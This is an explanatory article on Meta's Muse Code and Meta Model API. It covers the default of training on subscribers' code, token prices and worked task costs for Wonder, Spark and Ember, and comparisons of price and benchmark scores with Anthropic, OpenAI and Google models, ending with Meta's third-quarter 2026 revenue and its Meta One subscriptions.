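Code still leaves the programmer's computer when a customer opts out of training. Muse Code runs commands and edits files locally, but according to Le Fil IA the Wonder models run only in Meta's cloud, so Muse Code has to send them the text they need. Meta promises not to train on that text if the customer opts out, but the promise does not cover how long Meta stores it. Amplifying lists as unknown whether customers can have Meta keep no data at all. People whose contracts forbid them to send code to another company would break those contracts under either setting.

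### The dispute over training on customers' code

Le Recul objects that people paying up to $200 a month hand over their code unless they opt out. It calls this default the most important thing for a prospective subscriber to know, and complains that Meta disclosed it in the subscription documentation but not in the launch announcement. The complaint has force because many people never change default settings, so the permission Meta gets this way is weak evidence of what its customers would have chosen if asked.

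Meta's published argument for the exchange dates from August and concerns the discounted API tier. Meta says the low price "lowers the barrier to entry" and lets developers build prototypes and scale up experiments without the usual cost. This is reasonable for that tier, where a student with a public project gives away little and pays a few cents for work that would otherwise cost a dollar. The argument applies less well to the subscriptions, which cost the same with the mode on or off. Someone on the Maximum plan has also already paid $200, so the cost of getting started isn't a barrier for them.

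Critics had objected to Contributor even when it was opt-in. Sedai, a software vendor, argued that Meta would receive more than source code. The record of a session also includes the prompts, the agent's plans, its failed attempts and the corrections that senior engineers make before they accept a result. The corrections may be the most valuable part, because they show a model where it went wrong and what an expert did instead. Sedai also asked why companies that had avoided Chinese models over unproven fears of leaks would accept open collection by Meta. The comparison is only partly fair, because Meta states its terms and lets customers refuse, while a secret leak would do neither. But Sedai's objection became stronger once Meta made training the default for subscribers.

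Kilo's *Meta will cut your token bill 20x* predicts that the person told to keep a company's AI bill down will choose the cheap tier, and so set the company's data policy without meaning to. Kilo has an interest in this argument because it sells a competing tool that lets customers choose the model and the data terms separately. But the risk is real, and a $5 subscription may add to it, because an employee can pay that much without asking anyone, use the tool on the employer's code, and never learn that the setting exists.

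Others see the exchange as central to Meta's plans. In *The ads model reimagines AI APIs*, the investor Tunguz calls it the advertising model applied to AI, because customers give Meta data in exchange for a lower price, much as people give data to social networks. Tunguz presents the price gap between the two tiers as a surcharge for privacy, which at September's rates is $1.15 per million tokens of new input and $4.05 per million of output. Park (2026), in *Meta's Superintelligence Labs Ships Its First Product*, argues that the Contributor tier is Meta's real strategy and that Muse Code is the means of collecting training data. Park infers this motive from the price. Meta has confirmed that it wants the data, but not that it wants the data more than the revenue, and the limit of 100 requests a minute is hard to reconcile with a plan to gather as much as possible.

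Tunguz also wrote that no other provider of large models offered such an explicit exchange through its API. In the thread *Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one developer pointed out a similar offer from OpenAI, which had for some time given free API use to customers who shared their data. Another replied that OpenAI made this offer only to "some" users, and that they were not among them. Meta's discount is easier to get, since any developer in a supported country can get it by choosing a different model name.

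Other tools for individuals also train on user data by default. On 24 April 2026, GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, began training on data from personal plans for its Copilot assistant unless users opted out, according to thingdone's *Opting Out of GitHub Copilot Model Training* (2026). Mistral does the same with its Vibe product. Anthropic asks people to choose whether to allow training when they sign up, according to Le Recul. This takes a new customer a few seconds and removes most of the objection, because nobody contributes data without having seen the question. Meta could ask this during sign-up, when it already shows customers the plans and prices.

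Some of these rivals give companies more protection than Muse Code does. GitHub's contracts exclude data from Copilot's business plans from training, and Mistral opts enterprise customers out by default. None of the four reported Muse Code plans is a business plan with such a promise. A company can get that promise by running Muse Code with a Standard API key, which keeps its programmers' work out of training and gives them Wonder, but not Wonder Full. To use Wonder Full, Meta's strongest model, the programmers need Power or Maximum subscriptions, and the company has to make sure each of them has turned Contributor mode off.

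## The Meta Model API: paying for Wonder by the token

Developers who use Wonder through the Meta Model API pay no monthly fee, only for the tokens they use.

### Launch prices

Wonder costs three to five times as much as Spark 1.3 for new text, but only a third more for cached text. The Wonder prices below come from ModelIndex.ai's price page, *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed*. The Spark prices come from Meta's product page, *Muse Spark 1.3*.

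| US dollars per million tokens | Muse Wonder, 13 October 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3, September 2026 | Wonder price ÷ Spark price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $4.00 | $1.25 | 3.2 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.15 | 1.3 |
| Output | $20.00 | $4.25 | 4.7 |

On 10 November, LLM Reference's *Meta Model API Models* (2026) still listed Wonder's input price as $4.00, the highest among the seven Meta models it covered. Wonder's output price was also unchanged. Any change since then is unconfirmed.

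Meta charged the same three prices for Spark 1.1 in July, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Meta updated Spark twice without raising them, then sold Wonder as a separate, more expensive model. Developers using Spark keep the old rates until they change the model's name in their requests.

### The cost of one task

To work out what a task costs, multiply each kind of token by its price and add the results. If *C*, *N* and *R* are the numbers of cached input, new input and output tokens in millions, the cost in dollars is

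Wonder: 0.20*C* + 4.00*N* + 20.00*R*

Spark 1.3: 0.15*C* + 1.25*N* + 4.25*R*

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to finish a task. Over those steps it reads 1,000,000 cached tokens and 100,000 new ones, and writes 50,000. On Wonder, these tokens cost $0.20, $0.40 and $1.00 respectively, or $1.60 in total. The same task costs about $0.49 on Spark 1.3, so Wonder costs 3.3 times as much.

Without caching, Meta would charge the full input price for all 1,100,000 input tokens, and the Wonder bill would rise to $5.40. Every 100,000 tokens that miss the cache add 38 cents. Developers cause some misses themselves, for example by putting the current time at the top of a program's instructions. This changes the opening text that caching relies on, so they may pay full price for everything below it. Moving the time to the end avoids this.

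The price gap between the two models narrows in long tasks, where more of the input is repeated. The 200-step agent from the earlier example reads about 40.4 million cached tokens and 0.4 million new ones. If it also wrote 1,000 tokens at each step, the task would cost about $13.70 on Wonder, less than twice the $7.40 or so it would cost on Spark 1.3.

### Reasoning as output

In the 20-step task, output makes up 4% of the tokens but 63% of the Wonder bill, because one output token costs as much as 100 cached input tokens.

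Much of that output may be reasoning tokens. For Spark, Meta lists these separately in the usage record but charges the output price for them. If Meta treats Wonder the same way and the agent's visible work takes up 5,000 of the 50,000 tokens, the other 45,000 cost 90 cents. A harder problem might take four times as many reasoning tokens, which would raise the bill from $1.60 to $4.30 even if the visible output stayed the same length.

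Developers can limit this cost with the reasoning effort setting, which ranged from "minimal" to "xhigh" for Spark 1.1. They would be wise to limit reply length too, since Wonder can write up to 943,718 tokens in a single reply, according to ModelIndex.ai, and that would cost $18.87.

Reasoning makes up a smaller share of the cost in very long tasks. The 200-step agent's cached input costs about $8.08 on Wonder, and its output would cost more than that only if the agent wrote more than 400,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that cached input made up most of the cost in the company's own agent tests. A developer with long-running agents may therefore save more by shortening the record the agent re-reads than by turning down its reasoning.

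### Searches, limits and access

The only charge besides tokens is for web search, which eesel's *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing* lists at $2.50 per 1,000 queries. ModelIndex.ai gives $0.003 a search for Wonder, which is probably the same price rounded up. According to Nugraha, the fee is the same however much text a search returns, and Meta charges for tokens on top. Twenty searches would add 5 cents to the example task, about 3% of the Wonder bill and 10% of the Spark bill, not counting the tokens for the search results the model reads.

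In August Meta also said that it had no long-context premium, so the price per token did not rise with the length of a request. ModelIndex.ai showed only one set of rates for Wonder at launch, which suggests that this held for Wonder too. Long requests are still expensive. A request that filled Wonder's limit of 1,048,576 tokens with new text would cost $4.19 before any charge for output.

Rate limits for Wonder are unconfirmed. For Spark 1.3, Meta allowed each team 3,000 requests a minute at the Standard tier, according to LiteLLM, and in August Meta had a separate limit of 600 a minute for background jobs. A limit this high does little to protect a developer from the cost of a faulty program. If Wonder had the same 3,000-request limit and each of the example task's 20 steps took one request, a program stuck in a loop could run the task 150 times a minute, costing $240 a minute.

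Meta launched the API in July as a preview open only to developers in the United States, who had to join a waiting list. They received $20 of credit, enough for 12 of the example tasks at Wonder's later price. By August Meta was advertising wider access around the world. TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026) reports that Meta's page now says developers can also reach Wonder, Spark and Ember through Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud, which may help companies that already have contracts with those providers. The countries where Wonder is available and the prices the two cloud companies charge for it are unconfirmed.

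Meta's promise not to train on Standard data appears to cover all API use of Wonder. In the Spark price list, Meta says that it does not use such data "to improve our products", which also seems to rule out uses other than training, such as studying customers' requests to decide which features to build.

### A meter or a Muse Code plan

Programmers who want Wonder for their own work can pay by the token or subscribe to Muse Code. The table shows how much use of Wonder each plan's monthly fee would buy at per-token prices. The last column is based on $6.95 a task, the average Artificial Analysis measured when it ran Wonder at its highest reasoning effort on mostly difficult tasks.

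| Muse Code plan | Monthly fee, 16 October 2026 | Example tasks at $1.60 | Artificial Analysis tasks at $6.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | $5 | 3 | 0 |
| High | $15 | 9 | 2 |
| Power | $50 | 31 | 7 |
| Maximum | $200 | 125 | 28 |

The subscriptions look much cheaper for regular work. Everyday includes Wonder and allows at least 10 prompts every five hours. If one prompt starts the example task, a subscriber could run 10 tasks in an afternoon, which would cost $16 through the API. The plan would pay for itself with the fourth task of the month. Metered use suits people who need Wonder only two or three times a month, or who want Standard data terms without changing a setting.

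The comparison is rough because Meta sets the plans' allowances in prompts, not tokens. A subscriber whose tasks are all as large as the example may get fewer prompts than the published minimum.

Wonder Full has no token price, so no comparison is possible. The $50 Power plan includes both Wonder Full and the equivalent of some amount of metered Wonder, and public prices don't show how much each is worth. Wonder's token price can't reliably substitute for Wonder Full's, because Meta has not said how much more computing the stronger model needs.

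### Two credentials and two bills

Meta has not published a reason for limiting the subscription credential to Muse Code, but the figures above suggest one. If the credential worked everywhere, a company could run a product for thousands of customers on a $200 plan. That product would use the whole allowance day and night, which few individual programmers would do.

This division can lead to unexpected charges for programmers who use Muse Code to build software that itself depends on Wonder. Suppose a Power subscriber asks Muse Code to write a customer service program. The subscription covers writing the program, but when the subscriber tests it, the program calls Wonder with an ordinary API key, and Meta charges for every token. If 30 tests each use as many tokens as the example task, they cost $48, which almost doubles that month's bill. An agent that tests its own work could incur these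 charges while the programmer is away.

A subscriber could also pay twice for Muse Code. Programmers who switch to an API key when they reach their limit and forget to switch back keep paying by the token, while their subscription allowance, which renews every five hours, goes unused.

Meta's code examples for the API read the key from a setting named MODEL_API_KEY. Programs started from the same terminal can usually read it too, so it is easy to leave a key in place and forget which programs are using it. Giving each project its own key makes an unexpected charge easier to trace.

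### Muse Ember and the price of a finished task

Meta released Muse Ember on 9 November for small jobs that agents repeat all day, such as extracting data from documents, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026). It costs $0.10 per million tokens for new input, $0.004 for cached input and $0.50 for output. At these prices, the tokens for the example task cost 3.9 cents, which is about a fortieth of the Wonder bill and less than twenty web searches would cost.

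Unlike the earlier models, Ember has a long-context premium. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026) reports that all three rates triple for the whole request when it contains more than 200,000 input tokens. A request with 190,000 new tokens costs 1.9 cents to read, while one with 210,000 costs 6.3 cents. The 200-step agent would exceed the limit at step 99, and its input would cost about 49 cents instead of 20. A developer can avoid the premium by having the agent summarise its record before it gets that long.

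At their highest reasoning effort, Ember scored 36 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and cost $0.14 per task, while Wonder scored 44 and cost $6.95, about 50 times as much. The index combines results from office work, programming, science and general knowledge, and has given each area equal weight since Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October. The cost is a weighted average over the same tasks, so a company that only sorts invoices would probably pay much less than $6.95 for each one.

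Most of the difference in cost comes from token prices. Wonder costs 40 times as much as Ember per token for new input and output, and 50 times as much for cached input. If both models had used the same number of each kind of token, Wonder would have cost 40 to 50 times as much, which is close to the gap Artificial Analysis found.

Token prices can also be a poor guide to the cost of a task. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic with the same input and output prices as Ember, cost almost three times as much per task for the same score. It wrote roughly three times as many tokens, and its cached input cost more. Cost per task can also change between versions of one model. *Meta Muse Spark 1.2 pricing* (Kharisma, 2026) reports that Spark 1.2 had the same rates as Spark 1.1, but its cost per benchmark task was 37% higher, rising from about $0.29 to $0.40. Meta then reported that version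 1.3 used about 25% fewer tokens than 1.2 in its internal tests, which would have lowered customers' bills without any change in price.

The reasoning effort setting has a similar effect. Ember scored 33.9 at its second-highest setting, for 11.6 cents a task, and 35.8 at its highest, for 13.6 cents. The token price was the same at both settings, but scoring about two points higher cost 17% more per task.

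Whether Wonder's higher score is worth the money depends on the job. Wonder and Ember tied at 68.1% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, so developers doing that kind of work may gain nothing by paying for Wonder. Ember's main weakness is knowledge. It answered only 21.1% of questions correctly on a test of facts, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. This matters less when the software supplies the documents the model needs.

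A developer can also use both models, by trying Ember first and passing its failures to Wonder. If Ember succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of a task at Artificial Analysis' averages is

$0.14 + (1 − *p*) × $6.95.

This is less than the cost of using Wonder every time if Ember succeeds more than about 2% of the time. But something has to recognise Ember's failures. For code, software can often do this cheaply by running tests. If a person has to spend $3 worth of time checking each of Ember's answers, and would have accepted Wonder's unchecked, Ember needs to succeed about 45% of the time before the arrangement saves money.

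Ember may also weaken the case for letting Meta train on developers' data in return for a discount. According to TrustList, Spark 1.3 scores 37 on the index, only one point more than Ember. On the example task, a developer who lets Meta train on their data pays 2.2 cents for Spark 1.3 instead of 49 cents. Switching to Ember cuts the cost to 3.9 cents. Ember's name in the API lacks the "contributor" label, so developers can probably get this price and keep their data out of training.

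## How the prices compare with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Meta charges the same token prices for Wonder as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, which scores higher in independent tests. Meta's programming plans are a better deal, since Muse Code starts at $5 a month and Anthropic's cheapest plan with a programming agent costs $20.

### Subscriptions at $20, $100 and $200

Anthropic's plans are the easiest to compare with Meta's because the prices match at several levels. The Anthropic prices and terms below come from its *Plans & pricing* page. The table leaves out OpenAI's and Google's subscription prices because the current ones are unconfirmed. Fable is Anthropic's most expensive generally available model, above Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

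| Price per month | Muse app | Muse Code | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Free: 100 million tokens a week | – | Free: limited use, no programming agent |
| $5 | – | Everyday: 10–50 prompts per five hours, with Wonder | – |
| $15–20 | Power, $20: 500 million tokens a week (unconfirmed) | High, $15: 50–250 prompts per five hours, with Wonder | Pro, $20: more use than Free, with Claude Code |
| $50 | – | Power: 200–1,000 prompts per five hours, with Wonder Full | – |
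| $100 | Maximum: 3 billion tokens a week (unconfirmed) | – | Max: 5× Pro's use, some use of Fable, $100 in API credits |
| $200 | – | Maximum: 800–4,000 prompts per five hours, with Wonder Full | Ultra: 10× Pro's weekly use, some use of Fable, $200 in API credits |
| Date checked | 10 November 2026 | 12–16 October 2026 | 30 November 2026 |

Anthropic's limits cannot be converted into Meta's tokens or prompts, because Anthropic defines Max and Ultra as multiples of Pro but gives no figure for Pro. It says that how fast customers reach a limit depends on the model, the length of their chats and the size of their files. It applies both a five-hour and a weekly limit, except for verified Ultra customers, who have only the weekly one.

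Anthropic also sells Pro for $200 a year, which saves $40 and brings the monthly cost to about $17. Published price lists for Meta's plans give only monthly prices.

One Claude subscription covers more kinds of work than one of Meta's. Claude Pro includes chat, scheduled tasks, an agent in the Chrome browser and Claude Code, while a Meta customer needs the Muse app for errands and Muse Code for programming. Paid plans for both would cost $35 a month with Meta (Power in the app and High in Muse Code), compared with $20 for Claude Pro. A light user would do better with Meta, because the free Muse app takes on background tasks and Muse Code adds only $5. Anthropic's free plan has neither scheduled tasks nor Claude Code.

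The API credits matter to software developers. In the earlier example, the Muse Code Power subscriber who ran 30 tests of a customer service program paid $98, including $48 for Wonder's tokens. Running the same tests with Opus 5.5 on Claude's Max plan would also use about $48 of tokens, but the credits would cover them, so the bill would be $100 with more than half the credit left. Developers who rely on the credits may want to check whether unused credit carries over.

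### Token prices

Amplifying's *Coding Models Index* collects prices from the providers' documentation and dates each one. It has no entry for Google's Gemini 4 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, so the table shows earlier models from those companies. OpenAI's rates are for requests of up to 272,000 input tokens, and Haiku's are for up to 100,000.

| US dollars per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output | Date checked |
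|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Muse Wonder | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 12 October 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | 9 November 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 2 October 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 12 October 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 12 October 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | – | $50.00 | 2 October 2026 |
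| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 2 October 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | – | $0.50 | 2 October 2026 |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | – | $3.75 | 2 October 2026 |

Gemini's price is a promotion that ends on 31 December 2026, after which both rates double.

Wonder matches Opus 5.5 on all three rates. Opus came out three weeks earlier, on 22 September, so Meta may have copied its price. Wonder is cheaper than the two most expensive models, but the gap with Fable has narrowed. Fable 5.1 cost two and a half times as much as Wonder when Wonder launched. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much, because Anthropic cut Fable's price by 20% on 9 November, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

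Fable's cached input costs the same as Wonder's, which narrows the gap further in long jobs. The 20-step example task that costs $1.60 on Wonder would cost $3.00 on Fable 5.2 with the same tokens. The 200-step agent would cost about $13.70 on Wonder and $19.30 on Fable, only 41% more. Actual bills from Anthropic would be somewhat higher because it also charges for writing to the cache.

Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each cost half as much as Wonder on all three rates. Unlike Meta, OpenAI charges more for requests above 272,000 tokens, but even then Sol costs $4 for input, the same as Wonder, and $15 for output.

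### Meta's own comparison

Meta's model card, a technical document published with the release, compares the two Wonder models with Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 14 tests. All three rivals ran at their highest reasoning effort. By Le Fil IA's count, Wonder Full came first on six tests. The table gives ten of the 14 results, as Le Recul reproduced them.

| Test | Subject | Wonder Full | Best rival |
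|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Superintelligence Index (built by Meta) | Overall index | **59.1** | Opus 5.5: 55.2 |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Legal work | **13.1** | GPT-6 Astra: 8.6 |
| Vals Finance Agent V2 | Financial analysis | **59.1** | Fable 5.1: 58.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | **45.4** | GPT-6 Astra: 41.6 |
| MemoryBench (built by Meta) | Memory | **85.5** | Opus 5.5: 81.5 |
| HealthBench Pro | Health questions | 62.3 | **Opus 5.5: 65.6** |
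| JobBench | Professional tools | 75.3 | **Opus 5.5: 75.4** |
| OSWorld V2.1 | Operating a computer | 78.4 | **Opus 5.5: 81.8** |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0-AA | Programming in a terminal | 57.1 | **Opus 5.5: 59.6** |
| GDP.pdf | Work with documents | 33.2 | **GPT-6 Astra: 34.2** |

The standard Wonder scored 85.6 on MemoryBench, 0.1 points more than Wonder Full. On DeepSWE 1.1, a test of long programming jobs, Wonder Full scored 79.0, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 74.2 and GPT-6 Astra at 74.1. On ProgramBench, another programming test, the standard Wonder scored 50.0, compared with 70.5 for Opus 5.5.

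Several of these margins are too small to guide a purchase. Wonder Full led the finance test by 0.2 points and trailed on JobBench by 0.1. Its clearest lead was in legal work, where it scored about 50% higher than GPT-6 Astra, but its score of 13.1 means it still failed most of the tasks.

Meta also built a third test, FocusBench, which measures whether a model keeps working towards a difficult goal. A company can design a test around abilities it has trained its model for, so these results are weaker evidence than the others. According to Le Fil IA, Meta acknowledges in the card that it ran rivals' models on a best-effort basis and may not have found their best settings.

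Meta compared Wonder with two models that cost two and a half times as much and one that costs the same, but left out Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs half as much. Sonnet and Wonder Full tied at 56 on the Intelligence Index in October, according to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026). Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 53 and the standard Wonder 52.

### Independent scores and the cost of a task

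Those October scores come from version 4.3 of the index and are not comparable with later ones. In version 5, which replaced it on 27 October, Opus 5.5 still scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, but Wonder fell to 44. Artificial Analysis did not announce a total for Wonder Full. It ranked Anthropic and OpenAI models in the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon next at 50, so Wonder Full scored at most 50.

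Costs also changed between versions of the tests. Opus 5.5 cost $5.98 a task on the old version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, and $10.04 on the new one.

Meta's models may have lost ground because 60% of version 5 relies on private questions or answers, which developers can't include in their training data. But version 5 also dropped three tests and added one on scientific research and one on programming. Meta's models may just be worse at the two new tests, and the totals don't show which explanation is right. Wonder Full did come first on GDP.pdf, with 33%, although Meta's own card had put GPT-6 Astra ahead.

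Artificial Analysis also runs a Coding Agent Index, which tests a model inside a programming tool and averages three benchmarks. The table combines the two indexes. The coding results come from Artificial Analysis' *Codex vs. Muse Code*, and Fable's come from its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. All models ran at their highest effort except GPT-6.2 Sol, which ran at medium. Costs are averages at token prices.

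| Model | Intelligence Index 5 | Cost per task | Date | Coding Agent Index 2.1, 24 November 2026 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | November 2026 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 | 27 October 2026 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 | 27 October 2026 | 53 | $7.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 | 27 October 2026 | 52 | $1.51 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 50 or less | No token price | 27 October 2026 | 54 | No token price |
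| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 | 9 November 2026 | 44 | $7.59 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | $2.39 | 22 November 2026 | 37 | $4.34 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 | 9 November 2026 | 40 | $0.22 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | – | 53 | $5.12 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (medium) | – | – | – | 45 | $0.57 |

Fable's score comes from version 5.0.1, a minor revision with the same nine tests, so the version change is unlikely to account for much of Fable's 21-point lead over Wonder.

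Wonder Full's first place in this coding comparison depends on one benchmark. It scored 69 on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which consists of questions about code, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 55. Astra did better on the other two, by 64 to 60 on Terminal-Bench and 42 to 35 on FrontierCode, which measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept the agent's change. Wonder Full therefore looks strongest at understanding a large, unfamiliar program and weaker at producing changes that are ready to use.

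### Wonder by the token

At launch, Wonder's token price was less than half that of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Le Fil IA considered Wonder a credible alternative for companies with long-running agents, and early test results partly supported that view. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code 与 Muse Code*, a mid-October comparison that used an older version of the coding index, Wonder scored 63 at $8.05 a task and Fable 5.1 scored 62 at $12.39.

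The same comparison included a better bargain. Sonnet 5.5, one step below its highest effort, also scored 63 and cost $3.33.

By late November, an average programming task cost about the same on Wonder ($7.59) as on GPT-6 Astra ($7.63), even though Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much. Wonder cost as much because it processed 16 million tokens a task, compared with Astra's 3.5 million. Astra also scored nine points higher.

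Wonder compares less well with GPT-6.1 Sol, which has cheaper tokens and uses fewer of them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher than Wonder on the Intelligence Index at less than a fifth of the cost. At medium effort, GPT-6.2 Sol scored one point higher than Wonder on the coding index at a thirteenth of the cost, and took 8 minutes per task compared with Wonder's 27.

Cost per attempt still leaves out failures. If a model succeeds on a share *q* of tasks and each attempt costs *c*, the average cost of a finished task is

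*c* ÷ *q*.

If the coding index is taken as a rough success rate, a finished task costs about $17.30 on Wonder, $14.40 on GPT-6 Astra, $2.90 on GPT-6.1 Sol and $0.55 on Ember. If finding and clearing up each failure also takes $10 of someone's time, the costs rise to about $30 for Wonder, $23 for Astra, $12 for Sol and $16 for Ember. Sol is then cheaper than Ember, even though each Sol attempt costs seven times as much.

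These are averages over difficult tests, and Wonder may do better on a company's own work. For example, it tied with GPT-6 Astra on business workflows, though Ember did too. On the published evidence, paying for Wonder by the token is poor value for most new customers. It is cheaper per attempt than Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, but people who use those models probably need their higher scores.

Ember is the Meta model that undercuts rivals on price per token, although GPT-6 Luna has the same input and output prices. Luna cost slightly less per programming task, at $0.19, but scored only 26.

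### Wonder for $5

The price comparison is different on Muse Code's Everyday plan because Meta, not the customer, pays for Wonder's heavy token use. One average task from the coding index would cost $7.59 through the API, more than the plan's monthly fee.

The plan also compares well with buying tokens for cheaper rival models. Five dollars would pay for three such tasks on GPT-6.1 Sol or eight on GPT-6.2 Sol at medium effort. A subscriber could exceed either number on the first day if the published allowance holds for tasks this large.

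Anthropic's closest plan, Pro, costs four times as much, or a little over three times with annual billing. Pro includes more tools and may allow more programming, but Meta is much cheaper for an occasional programmer. Customers have to turn off Contributor mode to keep Meta from training on their work.

### Wonder Full for $50

Wonder Full has no token price. The early Artificial Analysis page showed its cost per task as $0.00, which could lead readers to think the model is free. The useful comparison is how many tasks $50 would buy elsewhere.

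That money would buy 33 attempts at average cost with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored two points lower on the coding index. It would buy 15 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored one point lower, at its second-highest effort setting, where a task cost $3.20 and the score was no lower than at the highest. A programmer who runs more than 33 tasks of this size a month pays less with Meta than with either. Wonder Full took about 34 minutes a task, so the plan pays for itself after roughly 19 hours of agent time, which many full-time programmers would reach in a week or two.

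In the October tests, Wonder Full and Sonnet 5.5 at its highest effort both scored 68, but Wonder Full took 29 minutes per task and Sonnet took an hour and a half. At per-token prices, Sonnet would have cost $14.19 per task.

For programmers choosing between Meta's plans, the later tests strengthen the case for Wonder Full. It led the standard Wonder by five points in October and by ten in November, after Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode. The two had scored almost the same on DeepSWE.

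Power's value compared with other subscriptions is less certain. At $50, it is half the price of Claude's Max plan, which includes Fable and $100 in API credits. Power costs $30 more than Claude's Pro plan, which includes Claude Code but charges extra for Fable. Power is good value for someone who programs most days and would otherwise pay by the token. Someone who also needs writing, research or office tools, or who programs only a few times a month, will probably get more from Pro.

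### Whether rivals keep models for subscribers

Anthropic limits how much of Fable its plans include, but any developer can buy the model by the token. Max and Ultra customers can use up to half their weekly limit on it, and Pro customers pay for it with usage credits. OpenAI likewise sells GPT-6 Astra through its API.

Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 to verified cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, without some of its safeguards. Google also restricts access to a cybersecurity version of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

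The closest parallel to Wonder Full is GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 23 November through its chat service and its subscription for programmers, before the model had a public API. But Z.ai said an API was coming, and it plans to publish the weights after more safety testing. Meta made no similar commitment in its launch announcement for Wonder Full.

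## Subscriptions and Meta's search for revenue beyond advertising

Paid AI is still a very small business for Meta. If a million people subscribed to the Muse app, 900,000 at $20 a month and 100,000 at $100, a year's fees would equal about 12 hours of Meta's advertising revenue. Executives expect to earn more from fees on purchases, sales to businesses and improvements to advertising than from subscriptions.

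### Third-quarter results

On 21 October, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for July to September 2026, 97.6% of it from advertising. The table adds figures from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) and from an abridged Chinese translation of the earnings call in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Change from a year earlier |
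|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $64.60 billion | +26% |
| Advertising | $63.06 billion | +26% |
| Other revenue from the social apps | $1.1 billion | +59% |
| Reality Labs (headsets and smart glasses) | $0.44 billion | −6% |
| Capital spending | $34.91 billion | +80% |
| Free cash flow | −$2.12 billion | Was +$10.63 billion |

The apps' other revenue comes mainly from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to message customers on WhatsApp. It grew by a much larger percentage than advertising, but the increase was only about $0.4 billion, compared with $13 billion for advertising. Little of that growth can have come from the new AI plans, because Meta had been selling Muse app subscriptions for only 23 days and Muse Code subscriptions for a month when the quarter ended. It released Wonder 12 days later.

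Meta expects capital spending (money spent on buildings and equipment) of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Most of Meta's capital spending goes to servers, data centres and networks.

Meta's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital spending, fell by $12.8 billion from a year earlier, while its capital spending rose by about $15.5 billion. A $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health reduced profit in the same quarter. But *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta will pay the states over the next decade, so the settlement probably had less effect on cash than spending on data centres did.

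Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that cash from Meta's main business lets the company expand Muse before Muse makes a profit. In the third quarter, that cash no longer quite covered Meta's building programme. Meta still had $82.4 billion in cash and securities, against $83.7 billion of debt, so it can afford to wait some time for Muse to become profitable.

On the same call, Zuckerberg described several ways to earn money from Muse. Most people will use it for free, and businesses will pay a commission when it helps them make a sale. People who need the best models or many tokens will subscribe, as will companies that want Muse for work. Meta will also sell its models to developers.

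### Meta One and the AI it includes

Meta One is a separate family of subscriptions for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta announced tests in May 2026, though the prices and countries in those tests are unconfirmed. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* that a wider launch followed on 15 September, with plans from $2.99 to $499 a month. *This is everything the Meta One subscriptions will offer* (Diaz, 2026) described the launch as a gradual roll-out. In late November, Meta still described Meta One as in "limited testing" and warned that options might vary by customers' location and account type.

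There are six plans. The table gives the AI use in each, as of 25 November 2026.

| Meta One plan | Intended customers | AI use included |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Individuals | More use of image and video tools |
| Premium | Individuals | A larger allowance for the same tools |
| Essential | Creators and businesses | More images and videos, more automated replies to customers, and more use of Facebook's assistant for creators |
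| Advanced | Creators and businesses | More than Essential |
| Expert | Creators and businesses | More than Advanced |
| Max | Creators and businesses | The largest allowance |

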